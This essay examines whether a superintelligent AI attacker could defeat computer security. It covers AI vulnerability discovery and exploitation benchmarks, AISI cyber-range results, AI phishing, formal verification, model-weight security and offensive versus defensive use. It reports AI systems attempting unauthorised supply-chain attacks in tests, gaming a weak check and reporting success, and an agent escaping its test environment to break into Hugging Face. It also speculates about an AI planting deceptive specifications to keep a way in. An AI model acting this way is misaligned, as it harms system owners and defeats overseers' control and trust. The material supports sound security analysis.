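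Alice's messaging app probably gets its encryption code from a library, a collection of code that many programs share. The best-known flaw in such a library, Heartbleed, was in OpenSSL. A browser could test its connection to a server by sending a short text and stating its length, and the server would send the text back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length against the actual length. If an attacker sent 4 characters and claimed to have sent 60,000, the server returned the 4 characters along with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords or its private key. When researchers announced the flaw in April 2014, it had been in released versions for two years and affected about half a million websites.

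A careful user keeps keys on a separate chip designed never to release them, but the chip may leak them through a side channel. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab demonstrated this with the YubiKey 5, a small device for secure logins. One step of its signature calculation took slightly longer for some secret numbers than for others. By measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes, Roche could work out the private key. The flaw, which he named EUCLEAK, had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level security evaluations. An attacker would have to obtain the device, open it and use equipment worth about €11,000.

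Alice's phone and the servers she depends on also run whatever their suppliers send as updates. In 2024 somebody using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Jia Tan had spent more than two years contributing useful work to the project, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed its overworked maintainer to share control. The backdoor would have let its owner run commands on many servers, and it checked the owner's digital signature so that nobody else could use it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it by chance while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long. At that point, most systems had not yet installed the affected versions.

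An insider can hand over the keys. John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, and his spy ring operated until 1985. Those keys let the Soviet Union read a million messages, by some estimates, and stronger ciphers would not have prevented this.

### How well AI finds flaws

AI models now find large numbers of software flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a month of tests at Anthropic. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to test them. The researchers started each copy of the model on a different file, beginning with the files the model had rated most likely to contain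 flaws, and used another copy to filter out trivial reports.

Mythos Preview found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. It also found thousands of other flaws that it rated high or critical severity. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the reports and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model. When Anthropic published the results in April, outsiders could check very few of the flaws, because suppliers had fixed less than 1% of them and Anthropic was withholding details of the rest.

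The oldest flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD numbers the data it receives with counters that start again after reaching a maximum, like the hours on a clock. To decide which of two numbers comes first, it went whichever way round was shorter. The code relied on no number being both before one point and after a later one, but on a clock this can happen:

```
from 9 forward to 2:   5 hours, so 9 is before 2
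from 4 forward to 9:   5 hours, so 9 is after 4
```

Another missing check let outsiders send such a number and crash the machine. Neither mistake did any harm by itself, and people had overlooked the combination for 27 years. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full search of a thousand runs cost nearly $20,000 and found several dozen other flaws.

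Some of the flaws were in popular cryptography libraries' code for TLS, AES and SSH (a protocol for logging in to servers). They would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages, for example. As with Heartbleed, the mistakes were in the code and the underlying mathematics was sound, as we would expect from Schneier's distinction.

Finding a flaw is easier than turning it into a working attack. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In the kernel, or core, of Linux, Mythos Preview found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it could not turn any of them into a working attack from outside, because other defences blocked it.

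Mythos Preview did better when it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine. Linux places its kernel at a random location in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know where to write. Mythos Preview used one flaw to find the location and another to overwrite the right data. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen attacks that combined two to four flaws and gave the model full control of the machine.

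Later models do better still, though how much better depends on the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. The post *GPT-6 Astra* on the company blog noze reports that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The lower score probably better predicts how the model would do against software that its suppliers keep up to date.

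### Breaking into a whole network

An intruder that controls one machine may still have to move through others, collecting passwords and permissions, to reach the files it wants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this skill on simulated networks called "cyber ranges".

| Range | Network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | About 20 machines, weakly defended | Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
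| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Company network with strong security | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first two results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. An attack on The Last Ones takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released up to February 2026 and reports that they got further when they had more computing power, with no sign of levelling off.

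AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find in those ranges, but it planted none in Zero Energy, the network described in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps. It belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research and has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its administrators use a dedicated workstation, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic. The models started on a machine connected to the network, with no passwords, and had to obtain the stored fingerprint, or hash, of the research administrator's password.

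GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). By comparison, the attack on HAWK cost about $100,000 and did not give anyone access to anything. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but an attacker who wanted a company's secrets would have little reason to start by attacking its encryption.

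A misconfigured router gave the models an unintended head start by letting them make connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they did not have to break into an outward-facing machine first. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords. An automated security program was running, but no security team was watching. The test therefore shows what a model can do once it is inside a well-built network that nobody is monitoring.

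Getting inside may be the easier part in many real organisations, where an attacker can try thousands of employees and forgotten servers. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. But he cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not show AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

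An earlier outside test of GPT-6 Astra supports his caution. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The head start may explain some of the difference from Zero Energy, and the two organisations may have meant different things by "hardened". GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's individual tests of network attacks, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 94%, but only 52% on tests of avoiding detection, where the older model scored 51%.

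Models have attempted supply-chain attacks too. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack during one of AISI's own cyber tests. These findings show what the models will attempt, but not whether a model could deceive a software project for two years, as Jia Tan did.

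### Deceiving people

A small 2024 experiment suggests that AI can write phishing messages about as well as a human expert. Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues, including Schneier, sent emails to 101 volunteers and counted how many clicked a link.

| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular (ordinary junk mail) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, without help | 54% |
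| AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI system searched the internet for information about each person and used it to write them a personal message. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the AI and the experts. Someone who clicks on a link also has not yet handed over a password. In a 2025 test by Heiding and the news agency Reuters, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on links in emails written with chatbots. Those emails were not tailored to each person, which may be why the figure is so much lower.

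Conversation gives an attacker more chances to persuade than a single email does. In an AISI study published in *Science* in December 2025, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade made it considerably more effective, and the models changed more minds when they packed their answers with factual claims, even though more of those claims were false. But changing somebody's view of a policy is different from getting a bank employee to break a rule. Both experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they probably understate what AI can do now.

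Better technology can make some deception useless. Haigh recommends passkeys, which replace passwords with digital signatures. The user's device signs a login only for the website the passkey belongs to, so an attacker with a convincing fake page gets nothing that works on the real site. The attacker would then need another way in, such as persuading the help desk to reset the account.

### What a superintelligent attacker would add

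Nobody has tested a superintelligent attacker, so any account of what it could do is extrapolation. The safest guess is that it would be better at combining small flaws, since current models already do this well. For less than £150, one of them found a five-step route through AISI's research platform that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

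Long chains are hard for people to find because there are so many possibilities. If a network has 200 small weaknesses, there are about 1.6 billion ways to use four of them in order:

```
200 × 199 × 198 × 197 = 1,552,438,800
```

Nearly all possible chains of weaknesses fail to get an attacker in. A human expert tries the few that look promising, while a superintelligent attacker could presumably explore many more and rule out bad ones sooner. But fixing one weakness breaks every chain that depends on it.

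Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from those that impose a hard barrier. A human attacker may get tired and give up, but a model can keep working at little cost. Defences that rely on tedium would therefore lose most of their value against a superintelligent attacker.

Such an attacker could also spend years infiltrating many projects at once. Jia Tan spent two years on one project, but thousands of AI copies could each become a trusted contributor to a different one. They would probably also notice a half-second delay before Freund did. This goes well beyond anything in the tests. The copies would also have to keep their false identities consistent for years while each project's other contributors could examine their work.

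Scale has a drawback when every attempt might alert somebody. Suppose an attacker sends the same message to 300 employees. Each has a 2% chance of falling for it and a 1% chance of reporting it:

```
at least one falls for it:   1 − 0.98^300 = 99.8%
at least one reports it:     1 − 0.99^300 = 95.1%
```

An attacker who sends phishing emails to many employees will almost certainly get in, but will also almost certainly be reported to the security team. A superintelligent attacker might do better to study the employees and write to only one.

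A superintelligent attacker's most dangerous and least predictable advantage would be its ability to discover new classes of flaw. In January 2018, researchers announced two processor flaws of a new kind, Spectre and Meltdown. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early. When the guess is wrong, they discard the result, but the discarded work leaves traces that another program can detect by timing the chip. Spectre affected nearly every modern processor and could expose secrets even in programs that had no mistakes. Chip makers had used this kind of guessing for more than twenty years. Several groups found the problem independently within a short time, so a more capable researcher could probably have found it much earlier.

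Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe belong to familiar classes. In AISI's Zero Energy range, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Researchers discover new classes of flaw this way, but AISI did not report that the models had found one.

### What would still limit it

An attacker can exploit a flaw only in a system it can reach. The EUCLEAK attack, for example, requires getting near the YubiKey. A superintelligent attacker could hire or deceive a person to steal the key, but that would take time and create a witness.

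Physically separating a machine from every outside network makes access harder still, though this defence has failed before. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges at an Iranian plant that had no internet connection, probably after somebody carried it in on a USB drive. But separation prevents the trial and error that the models used in Zero Energy. The attacker has to send in something that will work on a machine it may never have seen, and may not find out what went wrong if the attack fails.

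A defender who detects an intruder may be able to disconnect the machine before the intruder reaches its goal. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed most of a day to get through Zero Energy, which would give an alert security team time to act, but its fastest run was short enough to finish overnight. A superintelligent attacker would presumably be faster and harder to detect, though Irregular's results suggest that models don't automatically improve at hiding as they get better at breaking in.

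Finally, even a superintelligent attacker can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. But a flaw in OpenBSD went unfound for 27 years, so a search that finds no flaws is weak evidence that there are none. A machine-checked proof is much stronger evidence, but Spectre could have exposed data from even a proven program if the proof assumed that the processor wouldn't leak data.

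## Can systems be built that leave no way in?

Formal verification can rule out flaws that a search might miss, though only for one program and one kind of flaw at a time. It starts with a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. A person or an AI model then writes a proof that the program meets it, in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step.

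### A proof about three lines of code

This function returns one item from a list in memory, whose positions run from 0 to length − 1:

```
read(list, length, i):
    if i < 0 or i >= length: return "error"
    return list[i]
```

OpenSSL lacked a check like the one in the middle line, which is how Heartbleed exposed servers' memory. A suitable specification is that, for every whole number i, the function never reads outside the list. The proof has two cases:

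```
i < 0 or i >= length:   the function returns "error" and reads nothing
otherwise:              i >= 0 and i < length, so position i is in the list
```

These cases cover every possible i, whereas a tester would have to try up to 2^64 values to learn as much. If the programmer had typed `i > length` by mistake, the second case would establish only that i is at most length. That isn't enough, so the checker would reject the proof. An attacker could exploit the same gap by asking for i = length and reading one item past the end.

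Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject any invalid proof. People can therefore rely on a proof that passes the check without trusting the model or even understanding the proof.

Anyone relying on a machine-checked proof still has to trust the checker. In Lean, the checker is a small piece of code called the kernel, which has had bugs. One in summer 2026 briefly let through a false disproof of a famous conjecture, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The Lean community used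 several independent checkers on November's AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Two of them come with proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

If the proof is sound, no value of i makes the function read outside the list, so even a superintelligent attacker can't find one. Like the one-time pad's guarantee, this one doesn't depend on the attacker's intelligence or computing power.

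But the proof assumes that `length` is the true length of the list. If a program passed on a false length from an attacker, as in Heartbleed, the function would read far beyond the end of the list, even though the proof would still be valid. A proof about the whole program must also show that every part that calls the function supplies the true length.

### From one kernel to 123 libraries

For a long time, proving code correct was too slow for most software. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers completed their main proof in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code. The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day per line of C code.

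Firefox has used verified encryption code since 2017. The code's developers proved that it computes the right results, stays within its own memory and doesn't take different paths depending on secret values. Encryption code suits this kind of proof because it is short and mathematicians have already defined what it should compute.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed how much AI had reduced the effort of verifying software. They started with OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source libraries by feeding them huge numbers of generated files (fuzzing). For 239 of these tests, from 123 libraries, Claude proved that the compiled test program would finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check on any input under 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could never cover them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's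 No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof and found hundreds of bugs, according to РБК-Україна. In one decompression program, a counter could drop below zero, making the program write outside its memory. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, so fuzzing was unlikely to find it. Claude fixed bugs that it found and proved the corrected versions.

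These proofs cover single-threaded programs on a model of Linux and RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers or phones use. They also show only that the programs don't crash or misuse memory, so an image library that decoded every photograph as a black square could pass. Other researchers have begun to extend the method to common hardware. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most servers.

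In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents verified compiled code for one-to-one messages in the Signal protocol, which WhatsApp also uses. They proved that the code keeps messages confidential, authenticates the sender and limits the damage if somebody temporarily gets into a device. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the agents proved that the altered versions were insecure. The whole project took four weeks.

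Libnanews' *Signal* notes that the Signal proof still assumes the underlying ciphers are secure. A proof like this can rule out programming mistakes that an attacker could exploit, but it does not protect against an attacker who finds a new mathematical way to break the ciphers.

### The proposal for provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to extend this approach from programs to everything a powerful AI could affect. They argue that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define "guardrails" around dangerous actions. An AI would have to prove that its action met the guardrails' requirements, and secure hardware would check the proof before allowing the action. The AI could be incomprehensible or even hostile, because people would rely only on the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this the only way to guarantee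 control of an AI more capable than people.

In a passage reproduced in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that this is feasible. A proof about the real world depends on a theory of physics, and could become irrelevant if that theory is revised. In practice, ordinary mistakes are likely to cause trouble long before new physics does.

### Proving the wrong thing

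The three-line function shows how easily a specification can leave out a requirement. A function that always returns "error" never reads outside the list, so it meets the specification even though it is useless. The programmer also has to require that the function return the right item whenever i is in range.

Real specifications fail in similar ways. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that when AI agents wrote and verified security software, some defects survived the proofs. One program encoded data for a post-quantum method correctly at only one of the method's sizes. Another mixed up the order of values when deriving keys, yet passed every check. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. A superintelligent AI might deliberately leave itself a way in by suggesting a specification that looked complete but wasn't.

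The verification specialists June Andronick and Gerwin Klein warn that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. When DeepMind used agents to prove properties of Signal's encryption protocol, people had to review every specification, and the researchers spent most of their effort on specifications rather than proofs. They concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

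An Anthropic experiment suggests how useful a correct specification is. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 some old source code containing 21 known logic bugs. A logic bug occurs when a program breaks a rule that its programmers intended but may never have written down.

| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code | 11 | 20 |
| Trying to argue that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |

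Some models remembered many of the older bugs from their training, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), so the scores may be too high. But the gap between the columns is large, and it favours defenders, who should know their software's purpose better than an outsider does.

The reply to this objection is that people can read and correct a specification much more easily than a program. The Signal proof has about 6.5 million lines, while the specifications and machine descriptions that people must trust total about 26,000. Relying on people to check the specification works well for a rule such as "never read outside the list" but badly for "do no harm", which nobody knows how to write in a form that a computer can check. Tegmark and Omohundro's guardrails are therefore most convincing for narrow actions, such as releasing a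 key or installing an update, and least convincing for social systems.

### Machines that depart from the model

A verified program also depends on other software and on a chip. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a flaw in the Lean runtime, supporting code that the program needed to run but the proof hadn't covered.

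Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, can introduce errors too. Anthropic's researchers found new bugs in the Rust compiler and in Caliptra, a component that checks a chip's firmware before it runs. The Caliptra flaw could have let unverified firmware through.

Proving facts about the compiled program, as the Signal and OSS-Fuzz projects did, removes the need to trust the compiler. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes this but notes that people must still trust the models of the processor and of Linux. He would replace the label "formally verified" with a list of the properties proved and the assumptions the proofs rely on. *What the Proofs Assume* already does this for the seL4 kernel, and the kernel's developers consider the assumptions much more likely to fail than the proof.

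The chip may not behave like its model. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. A program could then change data without writing to it, which is impossible in most machine models. Engineers can verify both chip designs and software, and can add such effects to their models once they know of them, but a superintelligent attacker might exploit effects they don't know of.

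Even so, testers have found verified code to be unusually reliable. They spent six processor-years looking for errors in CompCert, a C compiler with a proof similar to seL4's. They found no bugs in its middle stages of the kind they had found in every other compiler they tested, as seL4 recounts. The testers were not superintelligent, but they used the same method on all the compilers, so the comparison is fair.

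### People and old code

A proof about a program can't rule out an employee giving an attacker access. A system can limit the damage, for example by releasing a key only when three people approve. Engineers can prove that the software enforces that rule, but not that nobody will deceive all three people.

The cost of verifying existing software is an easier problem. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines, and verifying it as seL4's developers did, at half a working day per line, would take around 90,000 person-years. AI has lowered the cost of verification. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) puts it at a few dollars per line of Rust code. At $5 a line, verifying Linux would cost $200 million, which several technology companies could afford.

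That figure is probably far too low. It comes from encryption code, which is small and well defined, while Linux runs many tasks at once and controls thousands of devices. Much old software also has no specification to check it against. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, found this problem in CPython, the program that runs most Python code. Python has no complete written definition, so in practice CPython's behaviour defines the language. Their AI agents translated 16% of the program into Lean and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for flaws that could crash the program or corrupt its memory.

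astrangeattractor, in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, suggests starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines, where the risk of failure is lower, and using other defences elsewhere. That seems sensible. An attacker who can't get through the verified part will look for a way around it, however, so the choice of what to verify first matters as much as the number of lines.

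### Removing routes without proving everything

Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent many flaws automatically. A C programmer can forget the bounds check in the three-line function, but Rust inserts one, so the program stops instead of reading outside the list. Google reported that memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, largely because its programmers wrote new code in memory-safe languages. They left most of the old code alone, reasoning that people gradually find and fix its flaws. Leaving old code in place is riskier against an attacker who can find flaws that people have missed for decades.

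Rust also lets programmers switch off some protections in sections marked "unsafe", which low-level code often needs. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* describes a public effort to prove that such sections in Rust's own core library are sound. Even a memory-safe program can do the wrong thing, such as accept a forged update.

Deleting code, or making it unreachable, removes every flaw in it, including those nobody has found. Anthropic used Claude to look for chances to do this in 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, people who had not logged in to a server could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a signature method switched off by default. After Anthropic reported this, the developers released a version in which such users can no longer reach about 20% of the code, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. Removing code, unlike proving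 it correct, requires no specification, but it works only for features people can do without.

What remains can be split into isolated parts, so that breaking into one doesn't give access to the rest. In 2015 the US defence research agency DARPA tested this on an unmanned helicopter named Little Bird, whose computer used seL4 to keep its parts separate. Hackers started with access to one part and had six weeks, but could not take control of the aircraft.

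Separate hardware gives stronger isolation, because the parts no longer share a processor or memory. Two machines can be connected by a "data diode", an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A power station can use one to send out readings while physically preventing commands from coming in. An archive of secrets can install one the other way round, so that new files can enter but nothing can leave. Neither arrangement suits a bank's website, which has to receive requests and answer them. Even an offline machine needs people to bring it updates, which gives malware like Stuxnet a way in.

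### Protecting AI models from the most capable states

AI companies face this problem with their own models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND defined five security levels according to which attackers each should stop.

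| Level | Attackers | Typical resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' routine operations | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

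AI already lets attackers with small budgets do more than the lower rows assume. GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's unmonitored Zero Energy network at a median cost well within RAND's budget for an amateur. A superintelligent attacker could exceed even the top row, since it could run far more than 1,000 copies of itself.

RAND's advice for the lower levels includes keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and watching for insiders. For the much more demanding Level 5, Nevo and colleagues recommend completely isolated networks for training and research, new hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy it, and physical limits on how fast data can leave. If the weights fill one terabyte and the only link out carries 10,000 bytes a second, copying them takes about three years.

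Such a slow link would suit an unreleased model with few users but could not support a popular one. If a billion people each received 1,000 characters a day, the answers alone would total a terabyte daily, and a thief could try to hide the weights among them.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether any laboratory reaches level 5, but the public evidence suggests that none does. In 2024 RAND judged that protection against the most capable states would need considerably more investment over the coming years. The stricter security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 did not aim to stop states that specifically targeted the company. CBS News has also reported recent break-ins at AI companies.

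## Is AI being used mainly for defence?

Several AI companies expect their models to make everyone else's networks safer, although AI companies have yet to show that they could keep the most capable states out of their own. Some investors and researchers made the same prediction years before the models were good at security work. The prediction is hard to test because few people who make it explain how they would measure it.

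### Who makes the claim

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, made an early version of the claim in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. According to Fortune (2023), he accepted that AI makes crime easier but thought it could also be used for defence. For example, he proposed countering faked videos with systems that let people verify their identity and confirm that content is genuine. Such systems normally use digital signatures, so they would fail against anyone who could forge those. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. When a16z later discussed "cyber resilience", its guest ran a company that builds autonomous systems for both offence and defence.

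Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told *Time* in 2024 that smarter, good AIs would take down bad ones, much as police and armies deal with people who behave badly. His argument assumes that the good side has the better AI. Meta was giving away the weights of its models at the time, so it had a commercial reason to play down what criminals might do with them.

Vitalik Buterin's claim is more cautious. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that some technologies make defence easier and others make attack easier, and that people should deliberately speed up the first kind. He did not expect profit-seeking companies to do this on their own. Buterin has an interest in the outcome too, since digital signatures protect the cryptocurrency he helped to create.

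The AI laboratories also attach conditions to their hopes for defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the company's defence programme as a step towards "a durable advantage" for defenders, but says defenders must act now to gain it. By June, Anthropic was hoping for a permanent advantage, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI describes a "Defender's Window", a short period in which organisations can use the best models to fix their systems before attackers get similar ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Both companies sell the models they want defenders to use. Google says people cannot defend at human speed against attacks at machine speed, and it also has a product for this problem, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'*.

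None of this makes the claim false, but it does mean that most of the evidence comes from companies with something to sell. "Mainly for defence" could mean any of the following:

- People use AI for defence more often than for attack.
- More money goes into defensive AI.
- Defenders have access to better models.
- AI prevents more harm than it causes.

### What people use AI for

Much of what the public knows about how attackers use AI comes from the companies that make the models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort the owners. The criminal also used the model to help decide which data to take and how much ransom to demand, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Another criminal used Claude to build ransomware for sale, and North Koreans used it to fraudulently get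 remote jobs at US technology companies.

That November, Anthropic described a much more ambitious campaign. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for four to six important decisions in each operation.

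Outside researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic had published none of the usual technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could use to check their own networks. The hackers had relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. Anthropic itself said Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that turned out not to work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. LeCun accused the company of scaring people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

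The percentage is also less impressive than it sounds, because a model that makes thousands of quick requests will account for most of the work on almost any measure, even if people make all the difficult choices. But the basic claim that a model can carry out most of an intrusion is much easier to believe now that GPT-6 Astra has got through AISI's Zero Energy network by itself.

In November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack to run without a person at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system behind it, which Google named exploit_agent. When the maker of a popular web application releases a security update, the system compares the old code with the new, identifies the flaw the update fixed, writes an attack and launches it at websites that haven't installed the update.

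The automation is well documented, but it is unclear how much damage it did. Google found stolen data on the same server, and the victims appeared to include French media and education websites. However, according to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, Google did not say how many organisations the attackers had hit or establish that an AI-written exploit had led to the thefts.

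Other attackers use tools written for defenders. ARTEX is an open-source AI tool for penetration testers, who break into a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The FBI warned in November that attackers had been using it against banks, hospitals, energy companies and government bodies since at least August, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Google says such tools currently sacrifice stealth for speed, which makes them relatively easy to detect.

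States are using AI in attacks too. Google's report describes groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea using it for espionage, deception and job scams. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says suspected Chinese government hackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in one Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen is a defence contractor, and its report urges the United States to speed up both offensive and defensive AI.

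In one of the year's best-known attacks, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because no human carried out the attack, it is hard to say whether an incident like this belongs in a count of how people use AI.

Nobody has counted how much AI use is defensive. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals have joined its defence programme. Cloudflare reports that most web traffic is now AI-led and that a minority of the bots are malicious, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. But the other bots aren't used for defence. Most are presumably collecting text or doing tasks for their owners.

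The public record would be misleading even if somebody added it all up. Companies announce their defensive projects, while attackers hide. Suppose there were 1,000 of each, and that companies announced half of the defensive projects while investigators discovered one attack in 20:

```
defensive projects made public:   1,000 × 0.50 = 500
attacks made public:              1,000 × 0.05 =  50
apparent share of defence:        500 / 550    = 91%
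```

Investigators may well discover fewer than that. Google learned about exploit_agent because its operator left a server exposed to the internet. A more careful operator would have been harder to find, and one who ran models only on their own hardware would have left no record at an AI company.

Attacks can also look like defence in AI companies' records. The group in the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that its members worked for a security firm and were carrying out authorised tests. Other attackers use stolen accounts, so their activity at first looks like a customer's. In one case, a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before somebody revoked the login details.

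AI is probably used more often for defence than for attack, because every software maker can lawfully scan its own code and far more people work in security than in serious cybercrime. But this is a guess about the number of users, and one automated attacker can do a lot of damage.

### Where the money goes

The money companies have announced is overwhelmingly for defence. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks and operators of critical infrastructure, plus $17 million in credits and support for open-source maintainers.

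These figures are hard to compare with other figures. A credit is valued at what the company would have charged, which may be much more than the service costs to supply. Giving credits can also win the company long-term customers. After the Glasswing credits run out, for example, participants pay $25 per million tokens that Mythos Preview reads and $125 per million that it writes.

Governments keep most of their spending on offence secret. One exception is a 2025 US budget law that gave the military's Indo-Pacific Command $1 billion for offensive cyber operations. The law didn't specify how much of this would go on AI, but the total is as large as OpenAI's offer.

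Criminals can also use AI that other people pay for. Google's incident responders dealt with several cases in 2026 in which intruders broke into a company's cloud account and used its AI services. The charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. Underground shops resell this kind of access. The spending would be recorded as the victim's, possibly as software development.

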